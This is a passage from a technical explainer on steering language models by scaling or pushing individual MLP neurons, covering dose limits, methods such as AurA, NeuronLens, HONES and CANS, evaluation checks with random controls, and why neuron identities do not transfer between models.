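In the sweep, distance stopped rising at a dose of 0.5, and the replies became vaguer instead of colder. This is far below the doses at which Liu saw Qwen models collapse, so an edit can stop being useful long before the text becomes incoherent. The limit varies even for this neuron, since a dose of 0.6 gave coherent, cold refusals in an earlier round. It also depends on the neuron and the sign of the dose. Steering the chosen neuron at −0.5 still gave coherent text, but steering a random neuron from the same layer did not.

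Chawla and Dhiman applied the edit while the model ran, so they could also change its sign from one message to the next. Replies written at +0.3 had average distance scores of 3.05 to 3.43. Replies at −0.3 averaged 1.39 to 1.55, close to the unedited model's 1.52 to 1.65. The character was already eager without any edit, so the negative edit had little effect. Someone who tested only the negative direction on these prompts could wrongly conclude that the neuron does nothing.

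A stronger push can weaken the intended effect. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) mathematically analysed pushes along chosen directions and found that some effects rise and then fall as the push gets stronger. They checked their predictions on eleven language models. This is a good reason to test strengths above and below the one that seems best, and to use the lowest that works reliably.

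### Pushing every neuron in one model

The Neuron Persona Library tested strong pushes on all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B. It pushed each neuron alone, once up and once down, and asked the model "Who are you?" Without a push, the model answers that it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. The library started each test at a dose of 1.25, retried at 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5 if the reply was incoherent, and kept the first coherent reply.

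In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7 produced "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them.

A dose of 1.25 is often too strong. About a million of the project's 1.9 million replies were retries, and no push had more than three, so at least 38% of the pushes must have given an incoherent reply at that dose. This is unsurprising, because by Liu's formula only 62% of the original stream remains at 1.25.

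Strong pushes also make replies harder to reproduce. About a third change when only the batch, the set of inputs the computer processes together, is different. A different batch probably alters tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic. The model always picked the highest-scoring token, so a rounding error could decide between two nearly tied tokens, and the reply would then continue from a different word. The identities were more stable than the wording. When 580 clear personas were rerun in three batch layouts, 536 (92%) reproduced. Less clear personas would probably reproduce less often.

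An entry in the library is weak evidence of what a neuron normally does. Some very odd identities were bound to appear, because there were so many attempts and the strongest coherent reply was kept each time. The smallpox neuron might respond to text about diseases, or it might produce that identity only when pushed far outside its usual range. Someone looking for a neuron that controls a persona could use the library as a list of candidates, then test them at lower doses and with other prompts.

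### Doses add up across neurons

When an editor pushes several neurons at once, their output vectors add. Suppose 100 neurons in one layer each get a dose of 0.03. The combined dose is 0.03 × √100, or 0.3, if their output vectors are all at right angles to one another, and 3 if they all point the same way. A set of neurons chosen for the same feature will probably fall in between, so a safe dose for each neuron doesn't guarantee a safe edit, and the editor should calculate the length of the combined vector.

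Editing many neurons to change a model's personality involves this trade-off. *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* reports that pushing neurons harder, or lowering the threshold for choosing them, strengthened the intended trait in Llama 3 8B but made the text less fluent. *DPN-LE* reports that existing personality edits reduce general performance because the edited neurons are also used for general knowledge. The methods below try to limit this damage by giving each neuron a different edit or by editing neurons only some of the time.

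### Dampening in proportion to AUROC

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) introduced AurA, an early method of this kind, to make language models produce less toxic text. They measured how well each neuron distinguished 500 toxic comments from 2,000 non-toxic ones, all taken from Wikipedia.

The first method tried was to set the neurons that best detect toxicity to zero. In the model MPT-7B, this reduced toxicity slightly when few neurons were edited, but zeroing more than 2,000 raised both toxicity and perplexity. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average loss on a text, so lower is better.) Multiplying the activations by 0.5 instead worked better and made it possible to edit about 4,000 neurons, but it required a search for the best factor as well as the best number of neurons.

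AurA avoids both searches by calculating a factor for each neuron from its AUROC:

factor = 2 × (1 − AUROC), for every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its activation, one with 0.9 keeps 20%, and a perfect detector keeps none. In MPT-7B, this scaling reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34. Applying the best constant factor to the best number of neurons reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 but raised perplexity by 0.92. AurA needs the graded factors, because perplexity rose above 1,000 when Suau and colleagues gave the same large set of neurons a single constant factor or set them all to zero.

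They measured toxicity by having a classifier score the models' continuations of 5,000 prompts, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. These are the results for four of their models:

| Model | Toxicity: no edit | Zeroing | AurA | Perplexity: no edit | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
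| Llama-2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AurA clearly did better on the first two models, but zeroing reduced toxicity more on Llama-2 and Mistral, with slightly lower perplexity. Zeroing had the advantage of a search for the best number of neurons in each model. It also lowered Llama-2's score on common-sense tests by about four points, while AurA barely lowered it. On Mistral, though, zeroing was the better edit on these measures, apart from a 0.3-point difference on the common-sense tests.

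Suau and colleagues suggest the newer models' gated neurons as a possible reason, but they did not test this. AurA scales sums before the nonlinearity, in every linear layer outside attention, so it can scale the gate and the up side of a gated neuron separately. If it scales both by 0.5 and the gate sum is originally 2, the activation falls by 79%. The same factor therefore has a different effect in these models than in the older ones, and an editor can't assume that a factor of 0.5 halves a neuron's contribution.

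### Editing only part of a neuron's range

Dampening still changes a neuron whenever it is active, including when it responds to something other than the target. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose editing it only when its activation falls in the range that is typical of the target. Their method, NeuronLens, records the activations on texts about the target and calculates:

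range = mean ± 2.5 × standard deviation

Suppose a neuron averages 4 on business news with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the edit zeroes activations within 2.5 standard deviations of that average, from 3 to 5. An activation of 4.2 becomes zero, while an activation of 1 on sports news stays as it is. Limiting the edit to this range helps only if the two topics produce different activations. If sports news averaged 4.5, the edit would remove most of the neuron's response to sports news too.

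Haider and colleagues tested the method by trying to stop models from recognising one class of text while preserving the others. In Llama-3.2-3B, they edited 30% of the units in one layer near the end of the network. On an encyclopedia dataset with 14 classes, both full zeroing and range-limited zeroing lowered accuracy on the target class by about 99 percentage points. Full zeroing also lowered accuracy on the other classes by 91 points, compared with 66 for the range-limited edit. In GPT-2 with extra training on the task, full zeroing lowered accuracy on the other classes by 15 points, compared with 1.5 for the range-limited edit.

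The range-limited edit also did less harm to the model's performance on general text. In the Llama model, full zeroing on this dataset raised perplexity from 7.0 to 12.2, while the range-limited version raised it only to 7.9. It is still a poor edit, because the model lost 66 points on classes the edit was supposed to spare. The GPT-2 result is much more encouraging, though that model had specialised in these classes.

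Setting everything in the range to zero creates a sudden jump at its edges. In the example above, an activation of 4.99 becomes zero and one of 5.01 stays the same. Haider and colleagues therefore also tried a graded version, which multiplies the activation by:

factor = 0.5 × distance from the mean ÷ (2.5 × standard deviation)

The factor is 0 at the mean and 0.5 at the edge of the range, so the jump is smaller. On the encyclopedia dataset, perplexity rose by only 0.4 to 0.6, and accuracy on the other classes usually fell by less than 30 points.

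Their "neurons" are single coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The method relies on the activations for each class roughly following a bell curve, which they confirmed for these coordinates. Many MLP neurons are close to zero most of the time and occasionally fire strongly, so anyone editing them should plot their activations before relying on a mean and standard deviation.

### Learning a factor for each neuron

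A formula based on detection can't tell whether changing a neuron will help. HONES, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for models that handle images, learns the factors from examples of the task. All the model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts one factor for each chosen neuron so as to minimise:

error on the task + β × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's, and β sets how heavily the method penalises that difference. Wang and colleagues learned the factors from 2,000 images, tested them on 3,000 others and averaged the scores on four tasks: answering questions, reading text, writing captions and matching images with text.

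| Edit | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Double the chosen neurons | 0.577 | 0.629 |
| Best single factor for the chosen neurons | 0.587 | 0.631 |
| Learned factors on random neurons | 0.572 | 0.625 |
| Learned factors without the KL term | 0.578 | 0.628 |
| HONES | 0.595 | 0.640 |

The gains are small, at 2.2 and 1.4 points. Learning factors for random neurons brought no improvement, so the choice of neurons matters. Without the KL term, learned factors did worse than one well-chosen factor for all the neurons. They probably fitted peculiarities of the 2,000 images, which the KL term helps to prevent.

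The factors helped only slightly on other datasets, raising LLaVA's average from 0.510 to 0.515 when used unchanged. Relearning them on a fifth of the new data, with the same neurons, raised the average to 0.526. This suggests that an editor can keep the same neurons when the data change but should relearn the factors.

### Weighing the benefit against lost capability

In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate a scaling factor for every MLP neuron without any training. For each neuron they estimate a benefit, g, and a side effect, F. The benefit is how quickly the wanted behaviour increases as the neuron's factor rises above 1. To reduce toxicity, for instance, they mark the toxic words in the model's own replies and measure how scaling each neuron would change their probability. The side effect reflects how strongly the same scaling would disturb the model's output on ordinary text.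 It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of ordinary continuations, plus a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero.

They then look for the changes with the largest total benefit that stay within a fixed budget:

total benefit = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

total cost = ½ × (F₁d₁² + F₂d₂² + …)

Here d is the change in the factor that multiplies a neuron's activation, so d = 0.4 means multiplying the activation by 1.4. In the best solution, each d is proportional to g / F.

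Take two neurons and a budget of 0.06. Neuron A has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 4, and neuron B has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, so B should change four times as much as A. Three ways of spending the budget compare as follows:

| Edit | Change to A | Change to B | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A, which has the larger benefit | 0.17 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Both equally | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
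| In proportion to g / F | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Ranking neurons by benefit alone would put A first, although B achieves more for the same amount of disruption.

For toxicity, Wu and colleagues limit the factors to between 0.25 and 1.75. They then multiply each neuron's output vector by its factor, so the edited model runs as fast as the original. They compared CANS with AurA, with ordinary finetuning, and with a simpler method that picks neurons by benefit and scales them all equally. Capability is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following:

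| Method | Llama-2 7B: toxic rate | Capability | Qwen3-4B: toxic rate | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.3% | 36.5 | 19.2% | 74.5 |
| AurA | 21.5% | 35.2 | 10.8% | 73.0 |
| Finetuning | 17.8% | 34.6 | 4.5% | 73.9 |
| Benefit only, equal scaling | 17.0% | 36.2 | 4.3% | 72.8 |
| CANS | 16.5% | 37.9 | 1.0% | 75.0 |

Most of the improvement over AurA comes from choosing neurons by their effect on toxic words, since the benefit-only method already achieves most of it. Accounting for unwanted effects as well mainly protects capability. The table shows each steering method at the setting with the lowest toxic rate, so an editor who has to choose the setting in advance may see smaller gains.

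The results for false answers are more uneven. In Llama-3.1-8B, CANS lowered the share of untruthful answers on a standard test from 17.75% to 0.75%, with almost no loss of capability. In Qwen3-4B, it only lowered the share from 32.5% to 29.75%. Part of the Llama improvement may come from the edited model declining to answer more often, because the method raises the probability of truthful answers and "I don't know" counts as one.

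Editing neurons can also change the safety behaviour of open-weight models, and Wu and colleagues warn that people could misuse such edits to weaken safeguards.

CANS estimates the damage from weakening each neuron separately, so it can underestimate the damage from weakening several redundant neurons at once. Wu and colleagues checked their estimates by halving the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time. Nearly all the predicted benefits and harms were within 20% of the measured values, so such interactions seem to matter little at that strength. But the estimates rely on slopes at a factor of 1, and should become less accurate as the factors move further from 1.

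## Checking that the edit did what was intended

An edit can change a model's replies in the intended direction for the wrong reason. In their study of neuron 7515, Chawla and Dhiman tried to rule out several such reasons and described what failed along the way. They wanted a chatbot to play a "distant crush", a fictional texting partner who is guarded but sometimes warm. They point out that a model might seem distant only because it inserts certain keywords, stops engaging with the conversation altogether, or writes so badly that its replies seem evasive.

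### Published recipes in a new setting

Chawla and Dhiman first tried four neurons from Neuronary, an online catalogue of single-neuron edits. The "Partner" neuron made the character use words like "partner" without changing its attitude, and the "Sleepy" neuron added talk of sleep. "Second Guesser" made the model echo the prompt or drop the role, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive, incoherent text. They later combined neuron 7515 with an affection neuron from the catalogue, hoping to mix the two moods, but the character became cute instead of guarded at every dose they tried.

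Not all of these are failures of the recipes. No one had published "Sleepy" as a way to make a character reserved, and it did roughly what its name suggests. But it did so by changing the topic to tiredness, and someone who saw only a few replies might mistake that for a change in the character's mood. "Secret obsession" failed more clearly, but perhaps only at the dose tested.

Watson and Bowling reported similar trouble in October 2026, Watson in *Persona neurons, pushed hard* and *What steering demos measure*, both on the website Quasiqualia, and Bowling in *I audited the viral Qwen neuron zoo*. According to Chawla and Dhiman, these replications show that many published single-neuron recipes are fragile or nonspecific. The effects vary with the dose, with quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision) and with the context of the test. One of Watson's reports also supports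 the view that the effect of steering may not fit a single label.

The dependence on dose is unsurprising, since a nominal dose is hard to interpret without the residual length. Quantization probably matters because it slightly changes every weight, and small numerical changes also altered many replies in the *Neuron Persona Library*. A recipe should therefore give the neuron, the dose, the typical residual length, the numerical precision and the exact prompt. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether a failed replication is evidence against the neuron's claimed effect.

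### From eight pairs of replies to one neuron

The published recipes didn't work, so Chawla and Dhiman searched for a neuron of their own. They first compared guarded replies with replies in the style of an AI assistant. The neurons they found either had little effect or made the character sound like a disengaged help desk. The two sets of replies also differed in who seemed to be speaking, so the comparison didn't isolate guardedness.

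They then wrote two replies to each of eight messages in the character's own voice, one guarded and one eager, of about the same length. For example, when asked "Can we meet again soon?", the guarded character answers "Maybe next week. I am busy, but we will see." The eager one answers "Yes, please! How about tomorrow? I can not wait." The model read each reply, and the researchers ranked every neuron by its average difference in activation between the two kinds of reply, adjusted for the length of the neuron's output vector.

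Neuron 7515, one of the candidates, produced cold refusals at a dose of 0.6 and effusive warmth at −0.6, while a random neuron at the same dose left the character close to normal. At 0.3, neuron 7515 made the character turn down an invitation but suggest an alternative, which was closer to the intended personality.

Even in the improved contrast, all eight eager replies contain at least one exclamation mark, and none of the guarded replies does. A neuron that responds to exclamation marks could therefore have ranked as high as one that responds to eagerness. We can tell the two apart by how the model behaves after the edit. Suppressing exclamation marks might make the replies look calmer, but it would hardly make the character decline an invitation and propose another time.

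### Rating the replies

In the final round, Chawla and Dhiman tested each edit on nine new messages, eight social and one arithmetic, and generated three replies to each message. Three language models from different vendors rated the replies. The average distances they gave were about 1.1 without an edit, 1.2 to 2.0 for the three random neurons, and 2.6 to 3.0 for neuron 7515 at the same dose of 0.3.

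The three random neurons also made the character somewhat more distant. The one with the largest effect produced 38% to 48% of the rise that neuron 7515 did, depending on the rater. Part of neuron 7515's effect may therefore come from steering any neuron this strongly, perhaps because that makes replies a little vaguer. Someone who compared the steered model only with the unedited one would have attributed the whole rise to neuron 7515.

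According to the paper, these averages cover 27 replies per edit, including those to the sum. But 27 whole-number scores cannot average 2.92, one of the published values. All the published averages are possible with 24 replies, so they probably cover only the eight social messages. If so, evasive answers to the sum did not inflate the distance scores.

Two of the raters gave identical distance scores to 256 of 324 replies. The unedited replies inflate this figure, because nearly all of them scored 1 and were easy to agree on. Chawla and Dhiman also note that the raters judged the same outputs and may share biases, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent experiments. The researchers also counted eager phrases such as "can't wait", a cruder check that needs no judgement.

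The human evidence is thin. A reviewer compared pairs of replies without knowing which edit had produced them, and rated many pairs "about the same". When the reviewer saw a difference, the reply from the edit to neuron 7515 was generally the more distant one. Two colleagues reportedly agreed, but there are no records of their individual answers. The average effect seems to be real, but someone chatting with the character might often not notice it. Some replies stayed enthusiastic even at 0.3, including one to news of a new job that began "OMG that's insane".

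### Changing the mood between messages

Chawla and Dhiman also changed the sign of the dose during conversations. A program set the schedule, so this tested whether the character followed an external control, not whether it developed moods of its own. The final conversations contained 24 planned switches between cool and warm. The three raters gave these counts:

| Neuron | Moved as planned | Moved the opposite way | No change |
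|---|---|---|---|
| 7515 | 18 to 21 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Random | 7 to 9 | 7 to 12 | 5 to 9 |

Editing the random neuron moved the character against the plan about as often as with it, as expected if its effect were unrelated to distance. This comparison matters because the mood of a conversation also changes on its own. The average change in distance from one reply to the next was 0.65 without any edit, 0.77 with the random neuron edited, and 1.40 with neuron 7515 edited.

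Control was weaker in an earlier round with irregular schedules. For neuron 7515, 34 of 57 switches (60%) went as planned and one went against the plan. The final round's rates of 75% to 88% may therefore be somewhat too high for other conversations.

Reversing the sign of a push helps to distinguish control from damage. If a push makes replies seem distant only because it disrupts the model, the opposite push will often make them seem distant too. Neuron 7515 mostly passes this test, although the character was already eager, so the negative push could add little warmth. A prompt that describes a reserved character would test the negative direction better.

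A method that can raise a behavior may not be able to lower it, and vice versa, so someone who needs to do both should test both. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared several ways of raising and lowering the Big Five personality traits in small Llama models. Only activation addition, which adds a steering vector, reliably did both for all five traits.

### Side effects on other tasks

With the edit, the character also sometimes replied "Who cares about math" when asked for 9 times 6. It answered correctly in all three trials without an edit, and in eight of nine with random neurons edited instead. With neuron 7515 edited, it answered in one of three trials at a dose of 0.3 and two of three at 0.4. Every number it gave was correct. The edit apparently made the character unwilling to answer but left the model able to multiply, though there were too few trials to give a reliable rate. An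 automatic accuracy test would have recorded the dodged questions as a loss of arithmetic ability, so the failed answers are worth reading as well as counting.

Without the character prompt, the effects were much smaller, so testing the edit only on ordinary tasks would have missed most of its benefit and most of its harm. On six ordinary assistant tasks, raters' average score for task completion fell from 4.06 to 3.97 at a dose of 0.3, and to 3.89 at 0.5. Warmth fell from 3.28 to 3.06 and then to 2.78. Editing a random neuron at 0.3 left both scores almost unchanged.

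The character's replies also became less coherent, with ratings falling from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6. This loss of coherence is common, and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, call it a major obstacle to steering a model's persona. They suspect the cause is the usual method of adding a vector to the residual stream, which affects many features at once. Pushing on a neuron also adds a vector to that stream, so it is likely to have the same problem.

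Chawla and Dhiman tested only one model, with one fictional character and short conversations. They did not compare the edit with a prompt telling the character to be guarded, or with a steering vector. The study therefore shows that editing the neuron can shift this character's stance, but not that it is the best way to do so. Shone and Dunlap did compare neurons with trained steering methods, though on other behaviours.

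### Checks for other edits

The same checks apply to most attempts to steer a model with neurons:

| Check | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Test on prompts that played no part in choosing the neuron or dose | The effect appears only on convenient prompts |
| Push random neurons in the same layer at the same dose | Any push of that size would do the same |
| Test both signs | The push disrupts the text whatever its direction |
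| Hide the edits from the raters | Raters find the change they expect |
| Rate fluency separately | Broken text counts as the intended behaviour |
| Test unrelated tasks in the setting where people will use the model | The edit harms something that no one measured |
| Record every neuron and dose tried | One success among many attempts looks like a reliable method |

Public demonstrations often have a different purpose and leave out some of these checks. *These neurons control territorial claims*, by Benson, includes an interactive map that shows how pushing each of 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B changes the model's answers about which country owns a territory. The map also displays prompts that Benson describes as "chosen to make the neuron's influence visible". Such prompts work well for showing that an effect exists, but they can't show how often it occurs. To estimate that, an editor would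 have to fix the neuron and dose first and then ask about territories chosen without looking at the edited model's answers.

A random control is especially important when the measure of success is vague. *BrainPatch* is a public tool for steering Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained model that represents activations using features that are rarely active. Steering the chosen feature moved the model's output away from normal, but steering with a random direction of the same length moved it further. The developer reports this as a negative result and gave the feature a neutral, numbered name. Almost any steering changes the output, so the measure has to capture the intended behaviour and not just the amount of change.

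The dose in the test should match the dose in use. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four doses. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated task. These vectors were built to behave this way, so the results don't show how often ordinary neurons do, but they do show that an edit that works at a dose of 0.3 may not work at 0.6, and that an editor who combines two tested neurons has to test the combination as well.

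The scoring can also mislead, and a replication that reuses the original scoring method can repeat its errors. In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen used Gemma 3 4B to repeat an experiment on neurons linked to false answers. Scaling the neurons changed how readily the model went along with requests, as the original work had reported. But when Nguyen audited the evaluation, he or she found flaws, including a problem with truncation. If a test cuts replies off early, it can miss a correction or a warning near the end, so an editor should check that the raters see complete replies.

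Checks for side effects should cover abilities that seem unrelated to the target. *DPN-LE*, which edits about 0.5% of a model's neurons to change its personality, also tests the edited model on reasoning tasks. A personality test alone would not reveal a loss of reasoning ability.

### Allowing for the search

Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers of 9,216 MLP neurons, or 294,912 in total, and Chawla and Dhiman ranked all of them using only eight pairs of replies. Suppose that no neuron had anything to do with eagerness, and that each was equally likely to be higher on either reply in a pair. The chance that a given neuron would differ in the same direction in all eight pairs is:

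2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128

About 2,304 neurons (294,912 / 128) would then look perfectly consistent by chance. Bringing the expected number below one would take 20 pairs. *DPN-LE* uses 1,000 pairs per trait, which makes such chance consistency negligible. More pairs don't help with a flaw that they all share, such as the exclamation marks.

Statistical significance is a poor filter in such a search. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared GPT-2's activations on Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on stiff AI-generated prose. Of the 32,768 neurons in the later layers, 27,122 differed significantly (p < 0.05), so the test hardly narrows the search. Chance alone would produce only about 1,638, so most of the differences are probably real, but they may reflect the texts' vocabulary, period or subject rather than their quality. Removing the neurons that the paper had linked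 to literary prose often improved the model's writing.

Ranking neurons by their estimated effect doesn't solve the problem either. A commenter on the forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* points out that even if neurons were random, you would expect a small set of them to have a large effect, especially after sorting by gradient. Testing candidates on the model's behaviour adds another round of selection. If a useless neuron has a 5% chance of passing such a test by luck, someone who tests 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one passes.

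New prompts remove most of this advantage, just as held-out texts do when an editor ranks neurons. Chawla and Dhiman used new messages in the final round, so their result is unlikely to be just a product of the search. But they chose the neuron and the doses over several exploratory rounds, and they acknowledge that the later tests don't make the project a preregistered experiment, in which researchers fix their plan before seeing any results.

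Random controls show how unusual the chosen neuron is, but three are too few to show much. If neuron 7515 were no different from the others in its layer, it would still rank first of four a quarter of the time. With 19 controls, that chance would be one in 20. The large gap in the ratings is stronger evidence here than the ranking.

Random neurons may also be too weak a control. The search tends to select neurons whose activations vary a lot in casual conversation, while a randomly chosen neuron may be almost inactive there. A stricter control would repeat the search with some of the guarded and eager labels swapped, then push the neurons that rank highest. The activations are already saved, so the new ranking would need no further runs of the model.

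None of this shows that neuron 7515 is the only one that can make the character this distant. If one neuron in 1,000 could do the same, the model would have about 295 of them. The other 294 wouldn't matter to someone who only wants a more reserved character, but they would be a reason not to call 7515 the model's "distance neuron".

Reporting the number of attempts lets readers judge how selectively the examples were chosen. Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* collects personas from a language model trained on text from before 1931. One search tried pushing single neurons 5,984 times and pairs of neurons 1,668 times. From the results, an AI system picked 42 "discoveries" for being surprising, specific and readable, about one for every 180 attempts. Breen warns that the collection's samples don't show how common such personas are.

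## Why the work is laborious and must be redone for each model

To test one neuron, Chawla and Dhiman had 324 replies to rate in their final round. Half answered single messages (six conditions with 27 replies each), and half came from conversations (three conditions with 54 replies each). Generating all the text needed only one graphics card. The slow part was probably writing examples, deciding what to test and judging the results.

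### The cost of each stage

Suppose an editor repeats the search on the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, but uses 20 pairs of written replies and 19 random neurons as controls, so that chance is a less likely explanation for the result. A reasonable plan would be:

| Stage | What the editor runs | Replies to read |
|---|---|---|
| Writing contrasts | Nothing, but there are 40 replies to write | 0 |
| Scoring all 294,912 neurons | 40 forward passes | 0 |
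| Causal tests | 20 candidates, both signs, 8 messages, 2 samples each | 640 |
| Dose sweep | 3 neurons, 10 doses, 12 replies per dose | 360 |
| Final comparison | No edit, the chosen neuron at 2 doses and 19 random neurons, 27 replies each | 594 |

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Scoring takes little compute because a single pass over a text gives the activation of every neuron, so the number of passes depends on the number of texts, not neurons. Generating replies takes more compute because the model needs about one pass per token. At 40 tokens per reply, the 1,594 replies in this plan take about 64,000 passes, or a little under an hour if the card produces 20 tokens per second.

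Reading the replies takes much longer, almost nine hours for 1,594 replies at 20 seconds each. Writing the contrasts adds more than three hours if each pair takes ten minutes, and ten minutes is not much time to match the lengths and remove accidental differences such as exclamation marks. These timings are guesses, but human work would still take up most of the time if they were wrong by a factor of three or four.

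The plan also assumes that everything works the first time. Chawla and Dhiman discarded their early contrasts and later rewrote the character prompt because the model sometimes went back to calling itself an AI. After such a change, the editor should repeat the final comparison and probably the dose sweep, since the earlier results apply only to the old prompt.

Pushing every neuron without scoring them first, using both signs and eight messages, would take 294,912 × 2 × 8, or about 4.7 million replies. At the same speed, the card would need 109 days. Processing many replies at once would greatly reduce that time, but reading them all would still take one person about 13 years of full-time work. Large searches therefore use language models as judges or test only a sample. Talkie, the model that Breen searched, has 547,840 neurons, and the first pass covered 400, or 0.07%.

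### Why a neuron's number means nothing in another model

An editor can't avoid this work by looking up neuron 7515 of layer 9 in a different model. Take a layer of two ReLU neurons with no bias and the input x = (3, 1). Model 2 is a copy of model 1 in which the neurons have swapped places, along with all their weights:

| Model | Neuron | Input weights | Activation | Output vector | Contribution |
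|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 1 | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

Both layers output (2, 3), and they would agree on every other input too, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. But setting neuron 1 to zero removes a different term in each model, leaving (0, 3) in model 1 and (2, 0) in model 2.

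A layer of Qwen3.5-4B has 9,216 neurons. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the process favors one order of these neurons over another. In a separately trained model, a neuron that does the same job as neuron 7515 could therefore be anywhere in its layer.

The sign and scale of an edit can be just as arbitrary. In a gated neuron, reversing the signs of both the up weights and the output vector reverses the neuron's activation but leaves the network's function unchanged, because the two reversals cancel. An edit of +0.3 in one model can therefore correspond to −0.3 in another. Doubling the up weights and halving the output vector also leaves the function unchanged, but it doubles every activation of the neuron. An instruction such as "clamp the neuron to 4" therefore doesn't carry over to another model, even if the editor has found the right neuron.

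### How many neurons recur

If order, sign and scale were the only differences, every neuron would have an exact counterpart in the other model, and an editor could find it by comparing activations. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this under favourable conditions, using five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated best with its own over 100 million tokens.

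With so many candidates, some correlation will turn up by chance. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues randomly mixed the activations within each layer and searched again. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, averaged over the four models. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 Small.

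Nandan, Chou and colleagues later repeated the measurement on GPT-2 Small at three points during training, in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025). The share of neurons with a close match rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. The share depends on an arbitrary cutoff. At the last point, it was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6. Even with the lower cutoff, nearly nine in ten neurons had no close match.

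Nandan and colleagues also found that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others supposedly changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe because the others make up about 95% of the model's MLP neurons. The comparison may instead have used a smaller group of controls. An editor shouldn't conclude from it that neurons without a match are unimportant.

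The universal neurons tend to respond to simple or common things. Many fire on a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have their own neuron. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, plurals, medical writing, or places in Canada or Japan. Someone who wants to edit features like these is more likely to find a matching neuron in another model than someone who wants to edit a trait such as guardedness.

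Models can still learn the same things despite these low percentages, because a neuron has no close match if another model spreads the same function over three neurons. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the residual streams of several models, which hold much of the same information in different arrangements. The best matches between single coordinates had a median correlation of only 0.14, but a linear map using all the coordinates of one model's stream explained about 61% of the variance in another's.

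An editor who has identified a neuron in one model can still use matching to look for candidate counterparts in another. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counts two neurons as a pair only if each is the other's best match. For example, a French neuron's best match in the new model might be a neuron for all Romance languages. If that neuron's best match in the first model is a different neuron, the rule rejects the pair.

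A matched neuron may still have a different effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire more often when the next token is a year, yet make years less likely. A neuron that promotes years could have very similar activations. Someone who matched the two and increased the activation to promote years would instead make them less likely. Matching can therefore replace part of the search, but not the causal test.

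### What changes with the architecture

GPT-2 uses an activation function called GELU, which resembles ReLU and never falls below about −0.17. A GPT-2 neuron therefore has most of its effect at positive activations, and "turn it up" usually has a clear meaning. Qwen's neurons are gated and can be strongly active with either sign, so someone moving from GPT-2 to Qwen has to change the ranking as well as the edit. Gerstner and Schütze's tool helps by showing example texts for each combination of signs.

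A channel in a convolutional network has one activation for each location in the image, so a 14 × 14 grid gives 196 numbers. To rank channels, the editor has to combine each channel's numbers into a single score, and the method affects the ranking. Using the highest value favours channels that detect small objects, while using the average favours channels that detect textures filling the picture. The editor also has to choose where in the image to apply the edit.

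In a mixture-of-experts model, identifying a neuron requires specifying its expert, and the neuron is active only on tokens that the router sends to that expert. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, an average expert receives about 3% of the tokens, so the editor needs 32 times as much text to get the same number of activations per neuron. The model usually also multiplies each expert's output by a weight from the router. With a weight of 0.2, the contribution of a steering change inside the expert is scaled to a fifth of its size, and the change isn't applied on tokens routed to other experts.

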